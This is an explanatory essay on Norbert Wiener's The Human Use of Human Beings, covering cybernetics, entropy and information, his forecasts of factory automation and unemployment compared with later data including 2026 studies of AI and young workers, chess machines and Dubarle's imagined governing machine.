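# Norbert Wiener's The Human Use of Human Beings: warnings about automation and society

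## The book and the theory behind its warnings

*The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, explains cybernetics to general readers and warns about what automatic machines could do to work and politics. Cybernetics was Wiener's name for the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies. A rewritten edition followed in 1954, and most later reprints use that text. The book's best-known forecasts concern factories with hardly any workers and a machine that would govern a population on behalf of the state. Wiener based them on a theory of messages. He also drew moral conclusions from this theory, some of which follow from it better than others.

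### From gun control to cybernetics

Wiener (1894–1964) took his doctorate at Harvard at nineteen and taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1919. In September 1940, with German bombers over Britain, he wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, and volunteered, as Najafi and Galison (2003) recount in *The Ontology of the Enemy*. He went to work on anti-aircraft fire. A bomber flies at an appreciable fraction of the shell's speed, so the gunner has to aim at where the plane will be some seconds later. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) explained why the plane's past track is a statistical guide to where it will be in the next few seconds. A pilot who turns too sharply loses consciousness or breaks up the plane, the controls take time to act, and a man under fire tends to fly as he was trained.

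Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow developed a prediction method based on this principle and tested it on tracking data from flights at Camp Davis. According to the abstract of Wiener's final report, *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control* (1942), predicting twenty seconds ahead from ten seconds of past flight gave no substantial improvement over existing practice. As his sponsors expected, the general theory found other uses, in smoothing data and designing electrical filters.

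After the war, Wiener refused to continue military work. In January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter refusing a researcher at an aircraft company who wanted a copy of a wartime paper for a guided missile project. Wiener (1947) wrote that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made it clear that "to provide scientific information is not a necessarily innocent act". He admitted that his refusal was a formality, since the government owned the paper and could hand it over. But he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

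*Cybernetics* came out the following year. Wiener and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth had connected the engineer's idea of feedback with the loops of the nervous system. Technology and Society's *Reintroducing Wiener* describes this as the first explicit link between the two. The book was full of mathematics, and Wiener wrote *The Human Use of Human Beings* to meet what he recalled in its 1954 edition as "a certain demand" for a version that lay readers could follow.

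### Orders and feedback

Wiener's thesis, as worded in the 1954 edition, is that "society can only be understood through a study of the messages" that pass within it and of its means of communication. A message is a pattern that carries information or a command. Wiener expected a growing share of messages to pass between people and machines, and between machines.

Wiener classed communication and control together because giving someone an order, like telling them a fact, means sending a message. An order is only effective if some message comes back to confirm that the other person understood and obeyed. The same exchange can take place with a machine. An engineer at a control desk sends a coded signal to an unattended hydroelectric station, the station's switches and sluices move, and a return signal confirms that they have moved. Wiener argued that the sender's situation is essentially the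 same whether the order goes to a person or a machine, because in both cases an order has gone out and a sign of compliance has come back. His claim does not address what it is like to receive the order.

The return message makes feedback possible. Feedback means returning information about the results of an action to whatever controls the next action. The classic case is the governor on James Watt's steam engine, in which two balls spin on a shaft that the engine turns. If the engine loses its load, it speeds up and the balls swing upward, moving a lever that partly closes the steam valve. The engine then slows, the balls sink and the valve opens again. No one has to foresee the loss of load, because the valve responds to the engine's actual speed rather than its expected speed. Wiener made the same point with a lift, whose outer door should unlock only when the lift is there, even if someone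 has pressed the button to call it.

Feedback can also go wrong. A gun that is corrected too strongly swings past its target, is corrected back the other way, and may oscillate more and more widely. Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether human beings ever show this fault. He answered at once that they do. In purpose tremor, which is often associated with injury to the cerebellum, a patient reaching for a pencil overshoots and goes into uncontrollable oscillation. This resemblance is only suggestive, but Wiener also reported measurements. He and Rosenblueth made the thigh muscles of cats contract rhythmically and calculated the frequency with the methods that engineers use for faulty control systems. They calculated about 13.9 contractions a second, while the observed values ran from 7 to 30 and mostly lay between 12 and 17. For reflexes, the parallel between animal and machine had some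 experimental support.

The theory has looser support when applied to societies. In 1777 a British army under Burgoyne marched south from Canada to meet another that was supposed to come up from New York. Through carelessness, the second army's orders never left England, and Burgoyne was defeated at Saratoga. Wiener concluded that the heads of governments, universities and companies need two-way communication with their subordinates, or they will base policy on a false picture of what those subordinates know. He used the word "learning" for feedback that changes the whole method of acting, as when an animal gives up one plan for running a maze and adopts another. An organisation that only sends orders downward can neither correct its mistakes nor learn.

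### Entropy and information

Messages lose detail in transmission and hardly ever gain any. Wiener connected this with the second law of thermodynamics, which says that entropy, a measure of disorder, tends to increase in a closed system. In a gas, for example, the molecules can be mixed in vastly more ways than they can be sorted, so random motion almost always mixes them. Wiener took this statistical view from the American physicist Willard Gibbs, who considered chaos more probable than order.

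Information has to do with probability too. In *Cybernetics* Wiener took as his unit the information in a single choice between two equally probable alternatives, the unit that engineers now call a bit. Claude Shannon of the Bell Telephone Laboratories arrived at the idea at about the same time, and the usual formula for the average information in a message is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible message and the sum runs over all of them. For a fair coin each side has probability 0.5, and log₂ 0.5 is −1, so H = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit. Now take a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. News of a head carries only 0.15 bits, since everyone expected it. News of a tail carries 3.32 bits, but it comes one time in ten. The average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits, less than half the value for the fair coin. The popular book has no formula, only the rule in words: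 the more probable the message, the less information it gives. Clichés, as Wiener put it in 1954, "are less illuminating than great poems".

Wiener also called information the negative of entropy, which can confuse a reader who has just seen H, because H has the same form and sign as the physicist's entropy. The two statements agree if H is the uncertainty before a message arrives and information is the uncertainty that the message removes. Wiener's further claim that information measures organisation is harder to defend, since a string of random letters has a higher H than a page of English, but nobody would call it better organised. H also does not measure meaning, and Wiener conceded that meaningful information is much harder to measure.

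Wiener used a puzzle from the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell to approach the question of how anything orderly survives if disorder tends to grow. In the puzzle, a container holds gas at an even temperature, but some molecules move faster than others. A tiny being, Maxwell's demon, guards a door and opens it only for fast molecules, while a second demon at another door lets through only slow ones. One side grows hot and the other cold, and the difference can drive an engine. The demons seem to have reduced entropy without doing any work.

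The flaw in Maxwell's demon is that it has to see the molecules, so light must strike them and then its eye. If the light is in equilibrium with the gas, it comes evenly from every direction and the demon can't make out anything. If it is not, collisions between light and gas gradually bring them into equilibrium, and the demon can no longer see the molecules. It can work indefinitely only with light from outside. The earth gets such light from the sun, which is at many thousands of degrees, and plants use it to make starch from water and carbon dioxide. Entropy can therefore fall in one place for a time while the total rises. Wiener described living things as "local and temporary islands of decreasing entropy" and compared machines with feedback to them. He regarded whether such machines are alive as a question about the meaning of the word.

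### Secrecy and the ownership of information

Wiener therefore thought Americans in the early Cold War were wrong to treat information as property and to keep it secret. He made this argument in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, chapter VII of the 1954 edition.

A good commodity keeps its value as it changes hands, and quantities of it add up, so that two ounces of gold are worth twice as much as one. Wiener's example was gold jewellery. A pawnbroker will always pay for the gold, but whether he pays for the workmanship depends on fashion and on who else is buying. Information is like the workmanship, and it does not add up either. Once one report of a coin toss has come in, a second report of the same toss is certain in advance and so, by the formula for H, carries zero bits. Copyright protects a story's wording but cannot stop a stream of weak imitations. Wiener thought patent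 law was still based on the craftsman in his shop, at a time when teams of scientists in industrial laboratories were producing the inventions.

Wiener argued against secrecy on the grounds that stored knowledge loses value as the rest of the world learns, so a country is safer if it keeps discovering things than if it guards what it has. "There is no Maginot Line of the brain", he wrote, referring to the French fortifications that failed to stop the German invasion of 1940. During the war, a type of integral equation that he had helped to solve came up in his own project and in at least two others, each with its own level of secrecy. Because the projects could not share the result, it had in effect to be discovered three times, with a delay that he put at six months to a year or more.

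Secrets about nature are the hardest to keep, because any competent laboratory can investigate the same question and get the same answer. The most valuable clue is that an answer exists. According to *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a scientist who knows this is "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". The United States had therefore given away the one secret of the atomic bomb it might have kept, which was that such a bomb was possible.

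The fifty per cent is a figure of speech, and the integral equation is a single case told by an interested party. Wiener did accept that secrecy can be useful for short periods, as with coded messages between small combat units, which are out of date within an hour or two. But entropy matters less to his argument than he suggested. A military secret usually loses its value because a rival makes the same discovery, which is a gain of information for the rival rather than an increase in disorder. The case against secrecy rests on the harm that blocked communication does to one's own scientists, and it would be just as strong without thermodynamics.

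### Ants, people and justice

In the 1950 edition Wiener called his book "a protest against this inhuman use of human beings". He had in mind organisations in which all orders come from above. Treating people as parts that only receive orders wastes their capacity to learn and choose. In Chapter III of the 1954 edition he argued against this on biological grounds, by comparing people with ants.

An ant's external skeleton cannot grow, so the young insect has to shed it and form a new one. The metamorphosis from larva to adult is so drastic that little memory is likely to survive it. Insects also breathe through fine tubes in which air moves only by diffusion. The time this takes grows with the square of the tube's length, so insects must stay small. Since their nerve cells are not much smaller than human ones, a small body has room for only a simple nervous system. An ant therefore has to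 behave almost perfectly from the start of adult life, following instructions built into its body. Wiener likened it to a computer that is fully programmed in advance (he called programming "taping") and has almost no feedback.

Human beings, unlike ants, are built to learn. A mouse lives three years and starts to breed at three months, a twelfth of its life. People reach puberty only after about a fifth of their lives, and those with a long education may spend some forty per cent of their lives learning. A society with permanent rulers and permanent workers imposes antlike roles on people, who are not suited to them. Wiener identified this ideal with fascism, but he also saw it in the businessman behind his "shield of yes-men" and in the laboratory head who resents a subordinate for thinking beyond his assigned problem.

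Wiener makes two complaints against a society of fixed ranks, and they need different kinds of support. The first is that such a society lowers its own chances of survival, because people in fixed roles adapt badly when circumstances change. This is an empirical claim, and the need for feedback gives some reason to believe it. The second is that such a society degrades human nature. Anatomy alone cannot establish this, since people are capable of many things, including cruelty, that no one has a duty to develop.

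In Chapter VI, Wiener explained justice through the motto of the French Revolution. In his account, liberty means that each person can fully develop his human possibilities. Equality means that what is just for A and B stays just when they change places, and fraternity is a good will between people that is limited only by humanity itself. He added that no one may use a stronger position to force a sharp bargain on someone else, and that when the state compels people, it should not take away more freedom than necessary.

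Law has to be clear as well as fair. Citizens must be able to work out in advance what a court will decide, whichever judge is sitting, so law is partly a problem of communication. Wiener used the land treaties between settlers and American Indians as an example of law that was neither clear nor fair. The Indians had neither the numbers nor the arms to bargain as equals. They also had no notion of private property in land, and meant to share hunting rights, while the settlers understood the treaties as outright sales. The theory of messages explains this misunderstanding very well, but it explains little about the unequal bargaining power, which would have remained even if every word of the treaties had been clear.

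### From physics to ethics

Wiener knew that parts of this chain of reasoning were weak. In a footnote to the 1954 preface, he acknowledged that some people doubted whether entropy in physics and disorganisation in living things are the same quantity. He wrote that he would have to evaluate their criticisms "sooner or later", and for the present he assumed that the difference lay in the systems, not the quantity. That is a large assumption for a book that applies entropy to both gases and governments. He had been more cautious in *Cybernetics*. When the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead urged him to apply his methods to social problems, Wiener answered that the statistics were too poor. He argued that good statistics need long runs under constant conditions, but social conditions change. Figures for the steel industry before and after the Bessemer process, for example, describe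 two different industries. The 1954 chapters on ants, law and secrecy use entropy as an analogy and never measure it.

Steve Heims, a physicist who turned to studying the social setting of science, raised two further objections in his introduction to a 1989 reprint. First, the chemist Ilya Prigogine and his colleagues had shown that systems far from equilibrium can move further away from it and settle into complex, stable patterns. This order arises by itself, without anything like Maxwell's demon. Second, Wiener tended to see positive feedback, in which a change reinforces itself, as merely destructive, but it can build such patterns. Heims suggested replacing Wiener's heroic fight against disorder with something closer to cooperation with natural processes.

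This leaves most of the physics intact. Wiener had already said that entropy can fall locally in a system out of equilibrium, and Prigogine's results add ways for this to happen. But they weaken the book's tragic mood, in which people are "shipwrecked passengers on a doomed planet" and every bit of order is a stand against the universe. If order is common, its value cannot come from being rare. Order can also be bad, as in the ant-state that Wiener detested, which is highly organised. A fall in entropy therefore cannot be what makes a society good.

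Heims raised the other, deeper objection, that cybernetics belittles subjective experience, including the experience of being alive, and counts feelings only as information useful for survival. He warned that without Wiener's benign social philosophy, cybernetics can serve a dehumanising or even a militaristic outlook. For example, Wiener's equation of orders to people with orders to machines holds from the sender's point of view, and a manager could accept it fully and conclude that workers are interchangeable with equipment.

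Wiener would presumably reply that people can learn. But he thought machines could learn too, and he wrote in 1954 that a machine duplicating human physiology would in theory duplicate human intellect. So the capacity to learn cannot be the only thing that makes inhuman use wrong. The rest has to come from the principles of justice, which he did not claim to prove scientifically. In the chapter on law, he wrote, "I can only state what I myself and those about me consider necessary".

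## The automatic factory and mass unemployment

In chapter IX of the 1954 edition, Wiener argued that managers who regarded workers as interchangeable with equipment would soon replace a large part of the American workforce, as the equipment became cheaper. Machines were starting to take over routine judgment, a change he called the second industrial revolution, and he expected it to cause worse unemployment than the Depression of the 1930s.

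### From muscle to judgment

The first industrial revolution replaced muscle. One of the steam engine's first uses was pumping water out of mines, work previously done by draught animals and, in the silver mines of New Spain, by slaves. Wiener thought this a great humanitarian step. He disapproved of the textile mills, which he blamed partly on engineering. A large steam engine was cheaper to run than several small ones, and the only way to carry its power to the looms was through shafts and belts, so owners crowded the looms into one building. The electric motor later removed the need for this, because every machine could have its own motor. Factory owners probably did not foresee this change when they bought their first motors, which looked like a new way of doing the old work.

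Wiener thought engineers had made the same mistake about the vacuum tube, a device in which a small voltage controls a large current. For years they used it only in telephones and radio. To illustrate its wider use, he described a ship on which he had crossed the ocean in 1915. Its steering engine amplified the quartermaster's movements, so one man could hold the course in a storm. Without the engine, ten or more men would have had to strain at the emergency wheels. Vacuum tubes could provide amplification for almost any purpose. A circuit that used very little power could work out what a machine should do, and further tubes could strengthen its signal until it controlled something as heavy as a steel-rolling mill. Gears could not do this, because a long train of them uses up the power it should transmit. According to Wiener, this was the first difficulty to defeat Charles Babbage, who tried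 to build a mechanical computer in the nineteenth century.

A machine could now make decisions with hardly any energy, separately from the heavy work. Wiener recalled telling Vannevar Bush in 1940 that the automatic factory was coming.

### Inside the car plant

Wiener's main example was the assembly line of a car factory, the part of the plant that employs the most people. A computer would read sensors and direct the machinery, with few or no production workers.

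Most of the sensors already existed. Photoelectric cells, thermometers, acidity meters and paper-thickness gauges could send readings electrically to a distant control room. They only needed a device to turn each reading into digits.

The computer would follow a program, or "taping", which could fix every step in advance or let the machine revise later steps in response to what happened on the line. Taping was a job for a highly trained specialist, but the factory would pay for it once and repeat only part of it when the product changed. Wiener thought people overestimated the price of the computer. The big mathematical machines cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, largely because nearly every one was a new design. Wiener doubted that a standard model built in tens or twenties would cost more than tens of thousands. A smaller model, good enough to run a factory, might cost a few thousand.

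Effectors are the parts that act on the work. Motors that turn valves were familiar, but nobody had a good substitute for a hand guided by an eye. Wiener suggested leaving small metal lugs on the car frame, with smooth surfaces as reference points. Spots of paint would guide a photoelectric device that brought the drill or riveter close, and the tool would then press gently against the lugs to find its exact position. He added that any competent engineer could think of a dozen other ways to do this.

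Finally, the sensors would report the result of each operation, and the computer would use this feedback to correct the next one. Automatic screw machines already made screws with hardly any human help, but they did not rely on feedback. Wiener reasoned that a computer could also check the quality of finished goods, because statisticians had reduced sampling to rules that a clerk could apply without understanding them.

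Others had similar plans, including two young Canadians, Eric Leaver and J. J. Brown, who published "Machines Without Men" in *Fortune* in November 1946. Noble (2011), in *Forces of Production*, a history of automatic machine tools, describes their plan for a factory with sensors, computers and "hand-arm machines", or industrial robots. Leaver and Brown admitted that it might cause waves of temporary unemployment. They wanted retraining, higher wages and a working week of two or three days, partly because mass production needs many customers who can pay. Wiener's idea of an automatic factory was therefore less unusual than his pessimism about what would happen to the workers.

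### Exposed jobs, sheltered jobs and the timetable

Wiener expected the use of machines to extend to "all labor performing judgments of a low level", in offices as well as on the shop floor. Cost accounts could come straight from the production line. Clerks could transfer incoming letters to punched cards, and much of the filing would then need no clerk. Canneries, paper mills and steel-rolling mills already used automatic machinery extensively because their product flows continuously. So did oil refineries and chemical works, where emergencies are so dangerous that it is better to plan the response beforehand than to rely on whoever is on duty.

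Wiener thought automation was unlikely to replace workers in small businesses, which could not afford the equipment, or in work so varied that almost every job would need a new set of taped instructions. He could imagine such machines in a wholesale grocer's or a car factory, but not in a corner grocery or garage. He thought farm labourers had some protection too, because they cover a lot of ground and have to cope with different crops and weather.

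Wiener expected the new tools to take ten to twenty years "to come into their own", though he admitted he was no expert on the economics that would decide the timing. He thought a war with a power like Russia would shorten this to less than five years. The army would take workers out of the factories, the government would pay for machines to replace them, and industrialists could buy the surplus equipment after the war. He based this on radar, which had taken about two years to become effective on the battlefield once the Second World War made it urgent.

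### The slave-labour argument

Wiener forecast mass unemployment because he saw the automatic machine, whether or not it has feelings, as "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor". Anyone who competes with slave labour, he wrote, has to accept its economic conditions.

An illustration with invented figures shows how this works. A machine costs $20,000 and runs 4,000 hours a year for five years, or 20,000 hours altogether, so its price comes to $1.00 an hour. Power and repairs add 20 cents. If it does the work of two people, then

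highest wage for the task = hourly cost of the machine ÷ workers replaced = $1.20 ÷ 2 = $0.60.

Workers who earn $1.40 an hour will lose this task unless they accept 60 cents. They could not legally do so in most U.S. factories in 1950, because the federal minimum wage was 75 cents.

Wiener was right up to this point, but the limit applies to a single task, and a person can usually do many. If another employer pays $1.30 for work that the machine can't do, the displaced worker loses ten cents an hour and stays employed. Wiener's word "precise" was too strong, because an owner could order a slave to do almost any kind of work, while a machine of 1950 could only do the work for which someone had built and programmed it.

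Automatic factories would cause mass unemployment only if three other things also happened. First, machines would have to take over most of the work that displaced people could do, or take it over faster than those people could retrain and move. Second, lower prices would have to fail to raise sales by much. Suppose a factory with 100 workers halves the labour needed for each car. It then needs 50 workers if sales stay the same, 60 if they rise by a fifth, and all 100 if they double. Third, the money that customers and owners save would have to create too few jobs elsewhere, either because they don't spend it or because they spend it on goods that other automatic factories make.

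Economists usually reply to Wiener's kind of argument by pointing to automation's other effects. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) describes two opposing effects. AI could replace workers whose tasks it can automate, but it could also make workers more productive and so raise the demand for labour. A machine can complement a worker by taking over the dull part of a job and making the rest more valuable. New machines also bring new tasks, such as taping and repair. Computer builders were already using this argument when Wiener's book came out. According to The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950), they expected their machines to create jobs "by the hundreds of thousands".

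None of this guarantees that the new jobs will come in time or suit the people who need them, which was Wiener's main worry. He thought that an end to repetitive factory work might be good in the long run and give people leisure, but he expected disaster during the transition. He expected industrialists to install whatever was immediately profitable, since an individual owner could take his profit and get out before the crash. This explains reasonably well why no single firm would slow down, but it doesn't show that spending across the whole economy would collapse, which his forecast also required.

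### The letter to Walter Reuther

Wiener had already tried to do something about it. Noble recounts that in the spring of 1949 an engineer from General Electric visited him for advice on automatic controls, and another man from the company invited him to lecture its engineers. He refused both, but he knew his silence would not stop anyone else. He approached a union researcher he knew and then an official of the typographers' union, but both were too busy with immediate struggles to pay much attention.

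On 13 August Wiener (1949) wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers. He predicted "the factory without employees" and described its computer, sensors and taping. He expected a critical situation within ten to twenty years, or large-scale unemployment within two years if there was a war. In the letter he also compared automatic machines to slave labour, a year before the book appeared.

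Wiener proposed two courses of action. The union could "steal a march" on the corporations by helping to make the machines and securing the profits for an organisation that worked for labour's benefit. Or, if Reuther preferred, they could try to suppress the ideas completely. Wiener offered to support either course without payment.

The first proposal was much better because it dealt with the problem in the illustration above. The machine saves $1.60 an hour in wages after its own costs, and the saving goes to whoever owns it, so workers who owned it would gain a profit when they lost their wages. Suppression had little chance of working. Wiener himself warned Reuther that the ideas were "very much in the air", and *Fortune* had published a plan for such a factory nearly three years earlier.

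Reuther was interested. According to Triclot, the two men corresponded for a few years and considered forming a permanent council of scientists and trade unionists, but never did. Noble quotes a letter of July 1950, early in the Korean War, in which Wiener warned Reuther that some businessmen and soldiers would use the war to get rid of the unions. The union later dealt with automation mainly through bargaining. In April 1955 the trade magazine Computers and Automation (1955) printed a report on automation presented to the union's bargaining conference. That June, Ford agreed to top up the state benefits of workers it laid off. This gave workers some protection against the transition that Wiener feared, but it did not give them a share in the machines.

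### A dinner for managers

Managers were also listening by then. TIME reported on a dinner in Manhattan where Wiener was the guest of honour of the Society for the Advancement of Management. The dinner probably took place in the later part of 1950. Remington Rand's vice president praised the UNIVAC computer that evening, and the company had acquired it only in February of that year. Another speaker talked of what a national emergency might do, which would have been odd phrasing after President Truman declared one on 16 December.

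That speaker was Luther Gulick, president of the Institute of Public Administration. He said the new machines could replace 78.4 per cent of the men in factories with more than 100 employees, and 16.5 per cent of white-collar staff. He estimated they would replace about 7.5 million workers in ten years, or about one in eight Americans then employed. TIME gave no method for these figures, and nobody could have known the percentages to a decimal place. The figures also include replaced workers who would find other jobs, so they are not a forecast of unemployment.

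Remington Rand's vice president, whose company sold the UNIVAC, said the machine could work out a complicated payroll for 10,000 employees in 40 minutes. He argued from history that people had always accepted new tools gradually, as the tools proved their worth, but he did not say how many clerks would lose their jobs.

### What happened to employment

In August 1950 Wiener told reporters that Russia and the mechanical brains might together drive the United States into a "decade or more of ruin and despair", according to a *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* story reposted on the blog Afflictor. This did not happen. By the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual averages, unemployment was 5.3 per cent in 1950. Over the next twenty years it was highest in the recession of 1958, at 6.8 per cent, and it was 3.5 per cent in 1969 and 4.9 per cent in 1970. In 1933, at the bottom of the Depression, about a quarter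 of the workforce was out of work. The number of Americans in work rose from about 59 million in 1950 to nearly 79 million in 1970.

Wiener's peacetime forecast was therefore wrong. His wartime forecast is harder to judge, because the Korean War was much smaller than the war with Russia he had in mind. Unemployment fell to 2.9 per cent in 1953, the year the Korean War ended.

Unemployment in the late 1950s and early 1960s revived the fear of automation, and in 1964 Congress set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, with Reuther as a member. Its February 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, found that productivity had grown faster since the war than before it, but without a sharp break. The commission blamed the high unemployment mainly on total demand, which had grown too slowly to absorb both the rise in productivity and the growing workforce.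 It found that technology had more influence on who lost their jobs, and that workers with little schooling were especially vulnerable. It wanted the government to keep demand growing and to offer public jobs to people who still could not find work. By the time the report appeared, after a large tax cut and with military spending rising, unemployment was already below 4 per cent even though automation had continued, which supports the commission's diagnosis.

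Wiener had also underestimated the engineering. Noble points out that most metalworking was done in small batches, and special-purpose machines cost too much to set up for each batch. Wiener thought such varied work would be safe, but much of it was done in the factories he expected to lose their workers. To automate it, engineers had to describe mathematically what a machinist did by "sight, sound, and feel".

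Record-playback was another way to do the taping. A machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the motions, which it then repeated. General Electric developed this system and dropped it. Noble argues that managers rejected it because it left too much control with the machinists, and that they preferred numerical control, in which a programmer wrote the instructions in an office. If he is right, the loss of skilled work was partly management's decision, and Wiener was wrong to write as if the automatic machine could only be the worker's rival.

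### Young workers and AI in 2026

AI can now make many kinds of routine judgment that no machine could in the 1950s, so Wiener's prediction of mass unemployment is more likely to come true. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, looked for signs of this in American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 per cent across their sample and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

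Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as it did in the others. Older workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the falls were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. Wiener argued that the machine drives down what an employer will pay for a task, but here base pay hardly changed, and employers seem to have offered fewer jobs instead.

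Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace knowledge that people can write down and learn in school, and complement what they learn from experience. That would fit Wiener's "judgments of a low level" fairly well. But they warn that their figures do not establish a cause. Some of the gap appeared before ChatGPT, it shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

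Results from Europe are mixed. The French Treasury reports an apparent slowdown in the employment of young workers, which it thinks could be linked to AI. It says studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because little time has passed and firms still use AI only modestly. Norway should be a good place to look for an effect, since 35 per cent of its workers used generative AI at work in 2025, against an EU average of 15 per cent. Yet researchers there tried three methods and found no evidence that AI makes young workers particularly vulnerable, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026). Young people's job prospects have worsened across rich countries, but this began before large language models spread, according to the OECD's *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026), which does not find AI responsible.

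The American results are a reason to take seriously the narrow version of Wiener's warning, that machines can close off routine work to people who have not yet learned anything else. They do not support his forecast of mass unemployment, although the American data stop in June 2026 and many firms are still working out how to use AI. French firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years, according to Genre and Parpais's analysis of a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms from early 2026. In a separate survey of euro-area firms, the Banque de France (2026) found that manufacturers and service companies that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth.

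## Chess machines, governing machines and badly chosen wishes

Wiener expected machines to judge more than car parts and cost accounts, and in chapter X of the 1954 edition he considered what would happen if generals and governments used them to make decisions. The chapter begins with helpful inventions, such as a glove that turned speech into vibrations on a deaf person's fingers. It then turns to machines with "some very sinister possibilities", starting with one that played chess.

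### Two moves ahead

John von Neumann, the mathematician behind the theory of games, had shown that every game of chess would end the same way if both sides played perfectly. Wiener thought this would probably be a draw. But a machine that plays perfectly is out of reach, because it would have to follow every possible game to its end, while one that makes legal but poor moves is easy to build. As a compromise, Wiener suggested a machine that would work through every possibility for two moves ahead, score the resulting positions, and choose the move that left it best placed.

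The machine could not look much further ahead, because the number of positions multiplies with every move. Suppose each position has 30 legal moves and a machine can score 10,000 positions a second. Two moves by each side lead to 30⁴ = 810,000 positions, which take 81 seconds to score. Three moves by each side lead to 30⁶ = 729 million positions, which take about 20 hours.

Claude Shannon proposed a better version of the same machine. It would score positions by control of the board and how well the pieces protected each other, as well as by the number of pieces. If the position after two moves was unstable, for example because an important piece was about to fall, the machine would look a move or two further. Shannon also wanted some randomness in its choices, so that an opponent could not beat it with the same sequence every time. Wiener accepted Shannon's guess that such a machine might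 reach a high amateur level or even master level, though he worried that it would run out of time.

An even better machine would record every game it had played and search the record for something useful. Wiener expected its skill to depend on its opponents and warned that bad opponents could ruin it, as bad riders ruin a horse.

He also distinguished between a learning machine's preferences, which make some behaviour more likely but leave room for other behaviour, and its constraints, which learning cannot alter. Unless the designer builds in the rules of chess as constraints, a machine that learns may turn "without notice" into one that does something else entirely. With the rules fixed, it can keep improving its tactics while still playing chess.

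Wiener expected too much from looking two moves ahead. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reported that no chess program could play much better than an advanced novice. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) gave a more careful forecast from Wiener's friends in the field, who expected master chess in 10 to 25 years. Bell Laboratories' machine Belle earned the rank of master in the United States in 1983. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, largely by searching far more positions than a 1950s machine could. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, given the rules of chess, learned to beat the best existing programs by playing against itself. Wiener was right about learning, but AlphaZero did not need the wide variety of good opponents he had recommended.

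### Dubarle's governing machine

Shannon had suggested that a chess machine might be a first step towards one that evaluated military situations. Wiener took this seriously because the theory of games had made a deep impression in Washington. Dominique Dubarle, a French Dominican friar, had already gone further in his review of *Cybernetics*, published in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, about two months after the book. Triclot (*La machine à gouverner*, 2010) counts the review among the first reactions in the general press of any country.

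Dubarle imagined a machine that collected information on such things as production and markets. From this and the average psychology of the population, it would work out what was likely to happen next and which decision was best. Anti-aircraft predictors already forecast pilots' movements, and chess machines suggested that a machine could choose a good move. Dubarle combined these ideas by treating politics as a game in von Neumann's sense, where each player chooses a strategy while considering the strategies of the others. This game would have many players and incomplete rules. The state would be the best-informed player and would coordinate everyone's separate decisions.

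Such a state would hardly need force. A grain merchant might hold back his stock because he expects prices to rise. A state that knows every harvest and warehouse can release its own grain on the day that hurts him most, so he has to sell according to the plan or go bankrupt. In Wiener's translation, Dubarle called this a choice between "immediate ruin, or planned co-operation".

Dubarle added that lovers of "the best of worlds" had something to dream of. The French text, reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), a tract against digital control, has "meilleur des mondes", a play on *Le Meilleur des mondes*, the French title of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Wiener's English loses the joke. Wiener also blurred a technical point. Dubarle cited the computers of the day as examples of exact, deterministic calculation, and said a governing machine would have to reason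 about probabilities instead. In Wiener's version, the existing computers seem to do so already.

Dubarle did not expect a governing machine soon. It would need a huge amount of information, and its predictions would be unstable, because the rules of human affairs change as people react to each result. Eight weeks earlier, President Truman had won an election that the Gallup Poll had predicted he would lose. Dubarle thought predictions could be stable under only two conditions. Either most people do not know what is going on, and skilled players exploit this ignorance and perhaps act to maintain it, or people willingly leave decisions to one or a few privileged players. He feared a world state in which deliberate injustice was the only way to secure the "statistical happiness of the masses".

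He called this a lesson of "cold mathematics", but he gave no proof, and some predictions come true even when everyone knows them. Suppose a candidate would get 55 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Suppose also that for each point above 50 in a published forecast, the candidate loses 0.2 points to the underdog. If the forecast is p, then

result = 55 − 0.2 × (p − 50).

A forecast of 55 is wrong because it produces a result of 54, whereas a forecast of 54.2 produces 54.2, even if every voter has read it. But the pollster has to know the figure of 0.2, which could change before election day. Dubarle was therefore right that changing reactions make prediction hard, but wrong to conclude that only ignorance or submission could make predictions stable.

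Dubarle soon played down the idea of a governing machine. In a September 1950 article in the journal *Esprit*, which Triclot quotes, he wrote that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it. Wiener still quoted Dubarle's 1948 review at length in 1954.

### The people who use the machine

Wiener feared that a person or group would use the governing machine to tighten their control over everyone else. He was not afraid that the machine would seize power itself, and in 1954 he called it "far too crude and imperfect" for that. Political leaders might not even need the machine, because they could use methods just as mechanical and indifferent to what people are capable of.

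Wiener thought the move toward a governing machine had already begun. American agencies wanted to apply the theory of games to military purposes, and he saw strong signs that the Russians were studying it too. He believed they had improved it by taking account of how easily the players tire. His evidence about the Russians was thin, since it came from their conduct rather than from anything they had written. His main point, which did not depend on that evidence, was that a group of officials who made policy by such a technique could already act as a governing machine without a computer.

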